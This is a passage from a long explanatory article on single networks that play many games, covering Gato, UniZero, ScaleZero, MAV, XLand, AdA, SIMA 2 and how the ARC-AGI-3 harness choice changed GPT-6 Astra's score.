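Earlier training helped far more when the new task was close to a familiar one. In Gato's original training data, the robot only stacked red blocks on blue ones. The team recorded 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on the real robot, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the new task.

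Early outside reactions to Gato were restrained. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called it the first big attempt at a unified model for embodied agents but judged that it did not yet fully benefit from sharing across tasks. *RoboCat* (2023) describes Gato's skill with robot arms as limited and presents an agent that focuses on robot arms. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) covers a wider range with a single agent, built on a pretrained model for text and images, that handles robots, video games and software interfaces. The paper reports that this agent beats or closely matches specialist systems, but warns that imitation alone rarely produces an agent that recovers well from mistakes.

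### UniZero: a planner for eight games

MuZero searches ahead and learns from its own play, while Gato does neither. Training one MuZero network on many games is therefore a different problem from training Gato, because the network must discover good play in all the games at once, and its mistakes affect the data it learns from next.

*UniZero* (2024), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions, redesigns MuZero with this aim. In training, MuZero encodes only the first observation of each short sequence, so its hidden state must carry all the relevant history, and later observations go unused. UniZero encodes every observation in the sequence and uses a transformer to relate them to each other and to the actions taken. During search, which is essentially the same as MuZero's, it keeps a memory of the last few steps.

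UniZero trained one network on eight Atari games. Every game used 64×64 colour pictures and the same 18 actions. The games shared the encoder, which processes the picture, and the transformer. Each game had its own output layers, or heads, which predict the next hidden state, the reward, the value and the best action.

| Game | UniZero, one network | MuZero, one network | UniZero, eight networks |
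|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,003 | 590 | 580 |
| Boxing | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,501 | 1,989 | 2,802 |
| Hero | 3,003 | 1,999 | 2,991 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 989 | 999 | 1,012 |
| Pong | 19 | −1 | 18 |
| Road Runner | 6,300 | 5,803 | 5,503 |
| Seaquest | 713 | 600 | 750 |
| Mean human-normalised score | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Median human-normalised score | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The joint UniZero network did better on average than eight separate ones. Its largest gain was in Alien, which the developers suggest benefited from its similarity to Ms. Pac-Man, another maze game. But the joint network was also larger than the separate ones, which may explain part of the gain.

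MuZero did much worse than UniZero when one network had to learn all eight games. In Pong, where a perfect score is 21, MuZero lost by a point on average, while UniZero came close to perfect. This MuZero was a reimplementation with an additional training loss. The table has no results for MuZero networks trained separately on each game, so it doesn't show how much of MuZero's weakness came from sharing one network across games.

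### When two games pull in different directions

The gradient g_k of game k lists, for each parameter, how quickly that game's loss would rise if the parameter increased slightly. To reduce the loss, training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. With several games, it adds their gradients and takes one step for all of them.

Two games conflict when their gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

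cos(g_i, g_j) = (g_i · g_j) ÷ (|g_i| × |g_j|)

The dot product g_i · g_j multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |g| is the length of a gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two games' gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A gradient conflict occurs when cos(g_i, g_j) < 0.

Imagine a network with only two parameters. Let Pong's gradient be (4, 3), with length 5, and Seaquest's (−1, 0), with length 1. Their dot product is 4 × (−1) + 3 × 0 = −4, so the cosine is −4 ÷ 5 = −0.8. The sum of the gradients is (3, 3). With a learning rate of 0.01, the step is (−0.03, −0.03), which changes the losses by approximately these amounts:

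- Pong: 4 × (−0.03) + 3 × (−0.03) = −0.21
- Seaquest: (−1) × (−0.03) + 0 × (−0.03) = +0.03

Pong improves and Seaquest gets worse, but the total loss still falls by 0.18. If Seaquest had trained alone, its loss would have fallen by 0.01. A training program that tracked only the total loss would record steady progress even as Seaquest got worse.

The gradients' relative lengths matter as much as their directions. If the two gradients had the same length, a small step along their sum would improve both games, unless the gradients were exactly opposed and cancelled out. With two games, a step harms the game with the shorter gradient only if the longer gradient's length, multiplied by the size of the negative cosine, exceeds the shorter gradient's length. In the example, 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is more than 1. The combined gradients of several games can also harm another game, even if none of them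 is especially long.

### The collapse on Seaquest

In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained UniZero on the same eight games and examined what happened inside the network. UniZero learned Pong quickly and kept playing it well. In Seaquest, a submarine game that demands more exploration, its scores rose at first and then collapsed. Its scores in Chopper Command followed a similar pattern.

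Three internal measurements changed at about the same time:

- More neurons became dormant, meaning that they produced almost no output for any input.
- The hidden states grew larger without settling at a stable size.
- The effective rank of the network's internal features fell. This measures how many independent directions the features really use.

If four directions carry equal shares of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one carries 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the network can hardly represent more than one kind of difference between situations.

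Pu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning the network becomes less able to change in response to new data. They attribute it to stronger gradients from simple games overwhelming those from complex ones, and to games competing for the same internal features. Once a neuron goes dormant, its gradient vanishes, so training can no longer revive it. The timing of the measurements fits this account, but we can't tell from timing alone whether the internal changes caused the collapse or accompanied it. Better evidence comes from changing the network and seeing whether the collapse goes away.

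The earlier UniZero results showed no such trouble. The UniZero paper reported 713 points for the joint network on Seaquest, close to the separate network's 750, and said that a joint network for 26 games reached a mean comparable to that of separate networks. Pu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, give the joint version a mean of 0.31 on the 26 games, compared with 0.38 for separate networks, and describe its decline as severe. The two papers' joint networks differed in depth, which may explain part of the disagreement. A group presenting a new design also has an interest in finding faults in the old one. Still, the later experiments track the failure over time, which provides more evidence about it than a table of final scores.

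### ScaleZero: separate experts inside one network

Pu and colleagues tried five changes to UniZero on the eight games. Adding a label for the current game sped up early learning but did not prevent the loss of plasticity. A different image encoder made little difference. One way of limiting the size of the hidden states stopped the collapse but held down final scores. Reweighting conflicting gradients helped in some games but made each training step about 40 per cent slower. The fifth change, a mixture of experts, gave the largest and most consistent improvement and became the core of their new system, ScaleZero.

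In an ordinary transformer, every input passes through the same processing layers. ScaleZero replaces some of these with eight smaller networks called experts, a shared expert that is always active, and a router that chooses one of the eight for each token. Leaving out the shared expert, the output for an input x is

MoE(x) = Σ_i G_i(x) · E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the router's weight G_i(x) is zero for every expert except the chosen one. An expert that took no part in processing an input receives no gradient from it.

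In the earlier example, suppose the router sends Pong to one expert and Seaquest to another, each with two parameters. Over all four parameters, Pong's gradient is (4, 3, 0, 0) and Seaquest's is (0, 0, −1, 0), so their dot product is now 0. A step with the same learning rate lowers Pong's loss by 0.25 and Seaquest's by 0.01, as if each had trained alone.

The separation is usually only partial. If each game's tokens are split evenly between two experts and the games share one expert, the chance that a token from each game goes to the shared expert is ½ × ½ = ¼. Pu and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, the expected conflict is then at most about a quarter of its maximum. Their proof assumes that the router can tell the games apart. It also doesn't guarantee less conflict early in training on 26 games, when the router chooses almost at random, because eight experts are too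 few for each game to have its own.

The measurements support the explanation for the expert layers. Gradients conflicted less there than in an ordinary transformer, and the router's choices became more specialised during training. Most of the remaining conflict was in the shared expert, which every game used. Conflict was about as strong as before at the output of the image encoder, which all the games also share.

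A router resembles the line of code that chooses between two finished networks by board size in the trivial version of the second step. But ScaleZero's router learns how to divide inputs among the experts, and the games still share the encoder, the transformer's attention layers and one expert. ScaleZero is a compromise between one fully shared network and a collection of separate ones.

### How ScaleZero compares with separate networks

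Pu and colleagues tested ScaleZero on three benchmarks and compared it with UniZero networks that had each trained on one task:

| Benchmark | Measure | Separate networks | One network per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | Mean human-normalised score | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 26 Atari games | Median human-normalised score | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 18 control tasks | Mean score | 787.2 | 769.7 |
| 18 control tasks | Median score | 875.1 | 887.3 |
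| Detective (text adventure) | Score | 295 | 280 |
| Zork1 (text adventure) | Score | 44 | 44 |

In two further text adventures, both approaches scored 10.

On Atari, the joint network matched the separate ones on the mean but fell short on the median. A few high scores can raise a mean, while the median describes a typical game. The joint version of UniZero had a mean of 0.31 and a median of 0.16. ScaleZero's experts raised the mean but left the median unchanged, which suggests that the gains were concentrated in the better half of the games. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that some interference remains and mention poor results in games such as Private Eye.

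The experts also gave ScaleZero more capacity. The main body of its Atari network has about 255 million parameters, compared with 57 million for joint UniZero, although both use about 56 million for any one input. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra capacity, and a comparison at equal total size would have helped to show how much.

On the control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the joint network scored higher than the separate networks on five, lower on eleven and the same on two. The averages are close, and each ScaleZero result is the mean of only two training runs. The scores for separate networks are identical to those in the UniZero paper, which allowed up to 500,000 steps of experience, while ScaleZero trained for 400,000. If Pu and colleagues reused the older results, the comparison slightly favours the separate networks.

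The near-parity in these results is at a low level of play. The mean of 0.39 is well below the human tester's 1, while MuZero's median on its own set of 57 games was 20.41. Most of that difference comes from the amount of practice. Even if ScaleZero trained on each Atari game for the full 400,000 steps listed, at four frames per step, it would see 1.6 million frames per game, or about seven and a half hours of play. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, 12,500 times as many.

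Sharing did not save computing time either. ScaleZero's Atari run took about six days on eight graphics cards, or about 48 card-days. The 26 separate networks took about seven hours each on one card, or roughly eight card-days. The joint network therefore took about six times as much computing time to train, though it had 366 million parameters and the separate networks had about 1.1 billion combined.

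### One design, three trained networks

Despite its title, *One Model for All Tasks*, by Pu and colleagues, uses a separately trained network for each of its three benchmarks, which together contain 48 tasks. The network for Atari has 366 million parameters, the one for controlling simulated robots has 340 million, and the one for text adventures has 250 million. The paper lists training on all three benchmarks together as future work.

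ScaleZero therefore reaches the second step of the scale within each benchmark. Across benchmarks, it is still one algorithm that produces several networks.

Even within a benchmark, every task has its own heads, and each control task also has its own encoder because the simulated robots supply different measurements. In the Atari network, the heads account for 81.5 million parameters. Separate heads let games with different rewards and actions share the rest of the network, but the program needs the game's identity to select the right heads, and someone must add and train heads for each new game.

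Pu and colleagues also propose dynamic parameter scaling, a method for dividing training time better among tasks. It first trains the whole network on every task and stops collecting data for a task once that task counts as solved. Then, in several stages, it freezes the existing parameters and adds small trainable matrices for the remaining tasks. Freezing keeps the later training from overwriting earlier skills. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix has 589,824 parameters, while an addition of the size they used has 98,304.

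On the control tasks, this method matched the separate networks' performance using 71.5 per cent of the experience that ordinary ScaleZero needed. Pu and colleagues expect a greater benefit where tasks vary more in difficulty, but they had not yet tested the method on Atari or the text adventures.

### One network for four board games

A single network that plays several board games also needs one format for all of them. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used text in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained one transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Chess960 is chess with the back-row pieces shuffled at the start, and in Hex each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

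Each input to the network, called MAV, begins with commands that specify the game and the outputs required. The position follows as text, in a format designed for that game. MAV can list the legal moves with an estimate of each one's value, write out the position after a move, and detect when a game has ended. One set of parameters therefore serves the same purpose as AlphaZero's network and replaces the rules in the search, as MuZero's dynamics function does. Unlike MuZero's hidden states, the positions MAV predicts are text that people can read.

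MAV did not learn from self-play. Schultz and colleagues labelled its training positions with specialist programs: Stockfish for chess and a different engine each for Connect Four and Hex. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, c, which they converted into a winning chance:

Win % = 50 + 50 × (2 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c)) − 1)

An advantage of one pawn, for example, gives c = 100 and a winning chance of about 59 per cent. MAV learned to predict these percentages, grouped into 64 ranges. It uses the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but it started from random parameters and trained only on game text, so its play used no general knowledge from ordinary language.

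Schultz and colleagues then combined MAV with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. They report that the combination plays chess at Grandmaster level when the search considers about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, which they compare with the number a human player considers. If MAV returns text in an invalid format, the program gives that branch the lowest possible value and searches elsewhere. In a second approach, they trained the network to write out a small search tree itself before choosing a move, and its play improved as they allowed it larger trees.

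Schultz and colleagues claim Grandmaster-level play only for chess, and report that MAV plays the other games at a strong level. The four games are also less varied than their number suggests, because chess and Chess960 share almost all their rules, and neither shogi nor Go is included. Even so, one network plays both chess and Hex, which differ in board, pieces and winning condition.

MAV learned to play many games in a way that resembles Gato more than AlphaZero. Both systems learned from the output of specialists, and adding a game would require a program that already plays it well or some other source of reliable evaluations. MAV goes beyond Gato's imitation because search can improve on its first choice of move. But the published training procedure does not feed those improvements back into a cycle of self-play, so MAV lacks the method that let AlphaZero keep improving without outside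 help, and that could take MAV past the specialists it learned from.

### Was separate training a choice?

Training MuZero separately on each Atari game was largely a choice, because the games shared a format and single networks for many Atari games already existed. Reed and colleagues cite work from 2018 to 2020 in which reinforcement learning agents did well on a whole benchmark, such as the 57 Atari games or DM Lab, with one set of weights. These agents did not plan as MuZero did, and they needed a lot of practice. Pu and colleagues say one of them, a 2019 method called IMPALA with PopArt, needed more than 200 million frames, though MuZero used far more than that on each game.

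Separate runs were also a reasonable choice for researchers who wanted the highest possible scores, because they cannot interfere with each other and can proceed at the same time on different machines. ScaleZero's greater use of computation suggests that a joint planner would not have reached the same results with less, at least with the designs available so far.

For AlphaZero, the games' different formats were a practical obstacle that better engineering could remove. Schultz and colleagues used text to remove it, and Soemers and colleagues had already transferred networks between games by describing boards and moves consistently. A shared format would not have guaranteed equal strength in chess, shogi and Go, because training one network on one game could still have interfered with learning the others.

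Getting one network to plan at champion level in many games looks like a technical problem, and the hard part seems to be learning the games together rather than storing what was learned. Reed and colleagues' Atari agent played 44 games above human level with one network, but specialist agents had already discovered how to play them. UniZero had to work out how to play eight games at once, and it lost its skill at Seaquest. ScaleZero reduced this problem by giving the games partly separate parameters. Its average score matched that of separate networks, but both averages were far below human level.

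More training could change this result in either direction. A joint network might learn more skills that the games share, or stronger play might require more specialised features and increase the competition for parameters. A fair test would train a joint planner and a set of separate MuZero networks on the same large budget, perhaps the 200 million frames per game that MuZero Reanalyze used. UniZero and ScaleZero trained on less than 1 per cent of that amount.

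## Agents tested on games they were not trained on

Gato, UniZero and ScaleZero played games they had trained on, except for a few new tasks for which Gato first received further training. To reach the third step of the scale, an agent must handle games that its developers left out of its training. DeepMind adopted this aim in July 2021. Its paper *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) acknowledges that AlphaZero "still trained separately on each game", as did the systems behind other successes of reinforcement learning, from Atari to Dota 2.

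### XLand: new games from familiar parts

DeepMind's answer was XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the tasks. As Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, each task has three parts:

- The **world** is a layout of floors, ramps and walls, with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs placed around it.
- The **game** gives each player a goal, made from simple relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something.
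- The **co-players** are the agents or simple programs that control the other players.

A goal can combine several relations. For example, let φ₁ mean "I am holding a purple sphere", φ₂ "I am near a yellow sphere" and φ₃ "I can see my opponent". Each is 1 when true and 0 when false. The goal

g = (φ₁ and φ₂) or φ₃

rewards the player for holding the purple sphere near the yellow one, or for seeing the opponent. The player earns one point for every step at which g is true, in a game of 900 steps that lasts two minutes. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, since the seeker must see the hider and the hider must stay out of sight.

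The agent receives its own goal and a first-person picture, but not its reward, so it has to recognise success for itself. It learned by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, on tasks that the training program kept neither too easy nor too hard. Training produced five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. An agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

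Stooke and colleagues held out 1,678 combinations of world and game for testing, each with seven different co-players. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the generated tests. The rest were impossible even for a person, mostly because they required the player to make an opponent hold an object or stand in a certain place.

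An agent counts as earning some reward if it scores one point out of a possible 900, so this measure tests breadth rather than skill. The agent's median score was 112 per cent, but 100 per cent is the best play of agents DeepMind had trained earlier, so we can infer little from it about how a person would do.

The held-out games also have much in common with the training games. The controls, physics and objects are the same in every task, and a new game is a new combination of known relations. DeepMind says the agent receives its goal as text, but a reader who commented on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that treating this as language understanding overestimates the result. Stooke and colleagues did design part of the network around the fixed structure of the goals. Still, the agent used one set of parameters to play thousands of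 games with goals it had not seen in training, which no AlphaZero or MuZero network had done.

### AdA: learning without changing the parameters

XLand's first agents did not have to discover their goal or how the world worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which had to discover hidden rules.

The team added production rules to XLand. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The game may hide all or part of a rule from the player. With these rules, the program can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

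AdA plays each task several times, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but AdA's memory does not. Its parameters θ stay fixed throughout. What changes is the history that the network takes as input:

π_θ(next action | everything observed, done and rewarded so far, including earlier trials)

An invented example shows how this can amount to learning. Suppose a player needs to find which of three pairs of objects produces a useful object, and a wrong choice ruins the trial. A player without memory succeeds with probability ⅓ in every trial. With no training between trials, a player that avoids pairs that have failed and repeats a pair that has worked succeeds with probability ⅓ in the first trial, ⅔ in the second and 1 in the third.

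AdA also learned this strategy in training, without anyone programming it in. Each training task came with between one and six trials, and reinforcement learning favoured parameters that led AdA to make good use of what it had found in earlier trials. In one held-out task, where a wrong pair of objects disappears when combined, AdA first tries different combinations. Once it has found the right one, it reaches it faster in later trials.

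The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that it had not trained on, and on over 80 per cent of them its score rose with more trials. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA and human players improved at a similar pace. The comparison of their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required using one object to move another.

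Two of the team's other experiments help explain the result. Networks that could look back at individual past moments learned to adapt, but an ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a single running summary, did not. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million improved scores on held-out tasks.

AdA is the closest so far to the self-training program the sceptic imagined in the first section. Its learning procedure is contained in one trained network, starts by itself and works within minutes. But producing that procedure took up to 100 billion training steps, and the team tested it only in XLand.

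### SIMA 2: adding a language model

SIMA 2 plays commercial video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It follows instructions in ordinary language. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, the agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model already trained on huge amounts of text and images.

The team trained this model further in two stages. First, they trained it to imitate recordings of people playing and a smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. Then they used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program could check. The model writes its commands as text, which ordinary software converts into key presses and mouse movements.

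The team kept several games out of this training and measured results on two of them, ASKA (a Viking survival game) and MineDojo (a set of tasks in Minecraft). SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than ten percentage points on both. It completed tasks from 26 of the 50 categories in MineDojo, while SIMA 1 completed tasks from two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game, with a person giving it instructions along the way.

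People new to the games also found the tasks hard, succeeding on their first attempts in roughly 19 per cent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored poorly.

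The held-out games were also less new to the agent here than in XLand. Minecraft was missing from SIMA 2's gameplay training, but Gemini had learned a good deal about it from internet data, and the team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. ASKA is a stricter test because it only came out in June 2024. Even there, gathering wood, crafting tools and navigating menus would have been familiar from other games.

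Gemini needed the gameplay training as well as its general knowledge. Without that training, Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0 per cent. But the training weakened some of the model's other abilities. SIMA 2's scores were about 15 per cent lower than the original model's on a mathematics test and about 20 per cent lower on a science test.

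The team also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, with one Gemini model proposing tasks and another grading videos of the attempts. Over several rounds, SIMA 2 improved until it passed the grader's success threshold on every task in a fixed set. This is a promising way to learn a game without human demonstrations. However, the practice trained SIMA 2 further on ASKA, so the improved scores no longer measure its ability in an unfamiliar game.

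### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Players tell SIMA 2 what to do, and XLand's agents receive a goal. In the interactive benchmark *ARC-AGI-3*, the agent also has to work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built 135 small games for the benchmark, avoiding words, numbers and resemblance to existing video games.

At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of five keys, undo its last move or select a cell, although each game allows only some of these. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two completed every level.

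The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human player completed a level in h actions and the agent took a, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h ÷ a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15.

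Suppose an agent playing a five-level game matches the human on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and third, and never completes the fourth. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ¼) ÷ 15, or 15 per cent, although it completed three of the five levels. The overall result is the average over all games. A score of 100 per cent requires finishing every level about as efficiently as the people who finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

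ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, which it made harder than the public games and deliberately different from them. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised paper of April. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's newer model.

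In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Under the same conditions as the higher score, Astra at maximum reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

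The 99.9 per cent run was efficient but expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two tests used the same network but differed in the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory.

OpenAI had found the problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but the oldest moves were dropped once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

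ARC Prize now tests models under both conditions. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
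| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra did about as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score with no extra reasoning was 34 points above the best result in the standard harness. TNW also corrects a comparison it had published between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because those scores come from different harnesses. The comparable score for Astra is 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 only at high effort, so Astra's high-effort score of 54.8 per cent is arguably a fairer comparison for that model, though developers may not mean the same thing by "high".

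Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the harness is part of what makes an agent, because an agent is a rule for acting on the whole history. A harness that deletes some of the history changes that rule even if θ stays the same, so Astra in the two harnesses counts as two agents. Similarly, if someone erased AdA's memory after every trial, it would have the same parameters but could no longer learn from one trial to the next. AlphaZero also consisted of both a network and a search program that used it.

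That answer alone is too permissive, because a developer could write the solution to a game into the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games but not others.

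According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to every user. This is also a sensible rule for judging whether a single agent is general. A memory system that developers fixed in advance and use for every task is part of the agent, as AdA's memory is, but a strategy that someone wrote for a particular game is the developer's work.

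By that rule, 99.9 per cent is a fair score for the agent that OpenAI offers its customers. The standard harness is still better for comparing models, because it tests them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general AI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

It is less certain how new the games were to Astra. The test games were private, but their format and 25 examples had been public for more than five months. A developer could generate many similar games and train on them, and ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, a Gemini model used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize doesn't say whether Astra had been trained on games of this type. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation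 but says it is not claiming that Astra is general AI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

### Broad agents and strong players

A language model can use the same parameters to attempt chess or an ARC-AGI-3 game and to hold a conversation. Its strength at chess is hard to establish because most published ratings compare language models only with each other.

Game Arena, from Google and its data-science site Kaggle, is a platform where AI models compete at games. In its first chess competition, in August 2025, models received the position as text and had no tools and no software to check that their moves were legal. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that each pair of models played more than 40 matches and that OpenAI's o3 won the accompanying exhibition tournament. According to the launch announcement, quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, language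 models played games "not very well atm!" By February 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings and had improved greatly on the previous Gemini generation.

These are Elo-style ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A player rated 200 points above another can expect to score about 76 per cent in games between them. Adding 1,000 to every rating in the pool would leave all such predictions unchanged, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. Chessdom reports that Stockfish has passed 3,700, based on games between chess engines. Subtracting Gemini's Game Arena rating from that figure would not give the difference in their playing strength unless some players had competed in both pools.

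Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two best chess players among the language models Game Arena had rated by February 2026. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* described language models in August 2025 as "still far from" the level of the top engine championship. That was a journalist's assessment of models that their developers have since replaced. A match between Stockfish and a current language model would be much better evidence. There seems to be no comparable rating for general language models at Go.

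Specialised training still helps at chess. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 8 billion parameters on chess, and it came close to the performance of much larger general models. MAV, the board-game network of Schultz and colleagues, reached Grandmaster level with search. Both results suggest that general models do not yet play chess as well as their size would allow.

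Game Arena has also introduced Werewolf, a game in which players talk to one another and try to identify the liars. Stockfish cannot play it. AlphaZero's chess network remains the natural comparison for strength, but a language model can play a wider range of games.

Tools would blur this contrast for the same reason harnesses do. A language model allowed to write and run code could write a chess program and let it choose the moves. The model would probably play much better, but its rating would then measure the model and its tools together.

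### What these agents owe to AlphaZero and MuZero

XLand's agents and AdA closely resemble AlphaZero and MuZero. Like AlphaZero, they used reinforcement learning without human examples, and XLand's agents trained against earlier generations of themselves. AdA's learning algorithm, Muesli, trains a model to predict rewards, values and action probabilities a few steps ahead, as MuZero does. The main difference is that AdA uses these predictions to improve its choice of actions directly, without searching a tree of possibilities.

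SIMA 2 and the language models tested on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to classify because their training combines methods with opposite histories. One of these methods is pretraining on human text. AlphaZero's developers presented learning from a blank slate as the achievement, and DeepMind still emphasised in 2021 that XLand needed no data from human players. By contrast, SIMA 2 is built on a model trained on human writing and images, and most of its gameplay data comes from recordings of human play.

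Much of SIMA 2's breadth seems to come from Gemini's pretraining. The SIMA Team credits Gemini's general knowledge for the wider range of Minecraft tasks the agent could complete, and for its ability to follow instructions in languages absent from its gameplay data. The team describes an earlier generation of agents, which learned from scratch, as too "brittle" to cope outside their training environments. SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 differ in more than pretraining, so their scores don't measure exactly how much it contributed. AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model.

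The second method is reinforcement learning from outcomes that a program can check. The case that this method was inherited from AlphaZero is stronger than for the first. The SIMA Team cites Mankowitz and colleagues' work on AlphaDev, a direct descendant of AlphaZero, when it introduces this stage of training. It also cites Silver and Sutton's essay on learning from experience when it argues that agents must learn from the consequences of their actions.

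In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying language model knows enough about it and the field provides an exact way to check answers. Chess and Go met the second condition for AlphaZero, which never needed the first.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that these models derive from AlphaZero. Reinforcement learning is decades older than AlphaZero, so a model can use it without deriving from AlphaZero. In an account that gives AlphaZero no role, ARC Prize traces OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, to researchers' finding that language models did better when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. It says OpenAI then developed the idea internally and built it into a model.

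These agents also largely lack search, the other half of AlphaZero's method. SIMA 2 has no search tree. A language model that reasons for longer uses more computation before it acts, as AlphaZero does with more simulations, but it writes text instead of exploring a tree. The amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 once the model could retain what it had already worked out.

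Current agents build partly on AlphaZero and MuZero, which showed how far practice with a reliable score can take a system. These agents use the same kind of practice, but it is mostly not the source of the breadth that lets them start on an unfamiliar game. Language models got that breadth mostly from human text, and AdA got it from billions of generated tasks.

One of ARC Prize's experiments with Astra complicates this division. ARC Prize gave the model a place to run code, and Astra wrote its own software for each game, including models of how the game worked, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with moving guards, it added a program to predict their patrols and another to check those predictions against what happened. While playing, Astra built a simpler version of MuZero's combination of game model and search, and it may well have learned how by reading about the method.

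## What AlphaGo Zero was taken to show about general AI

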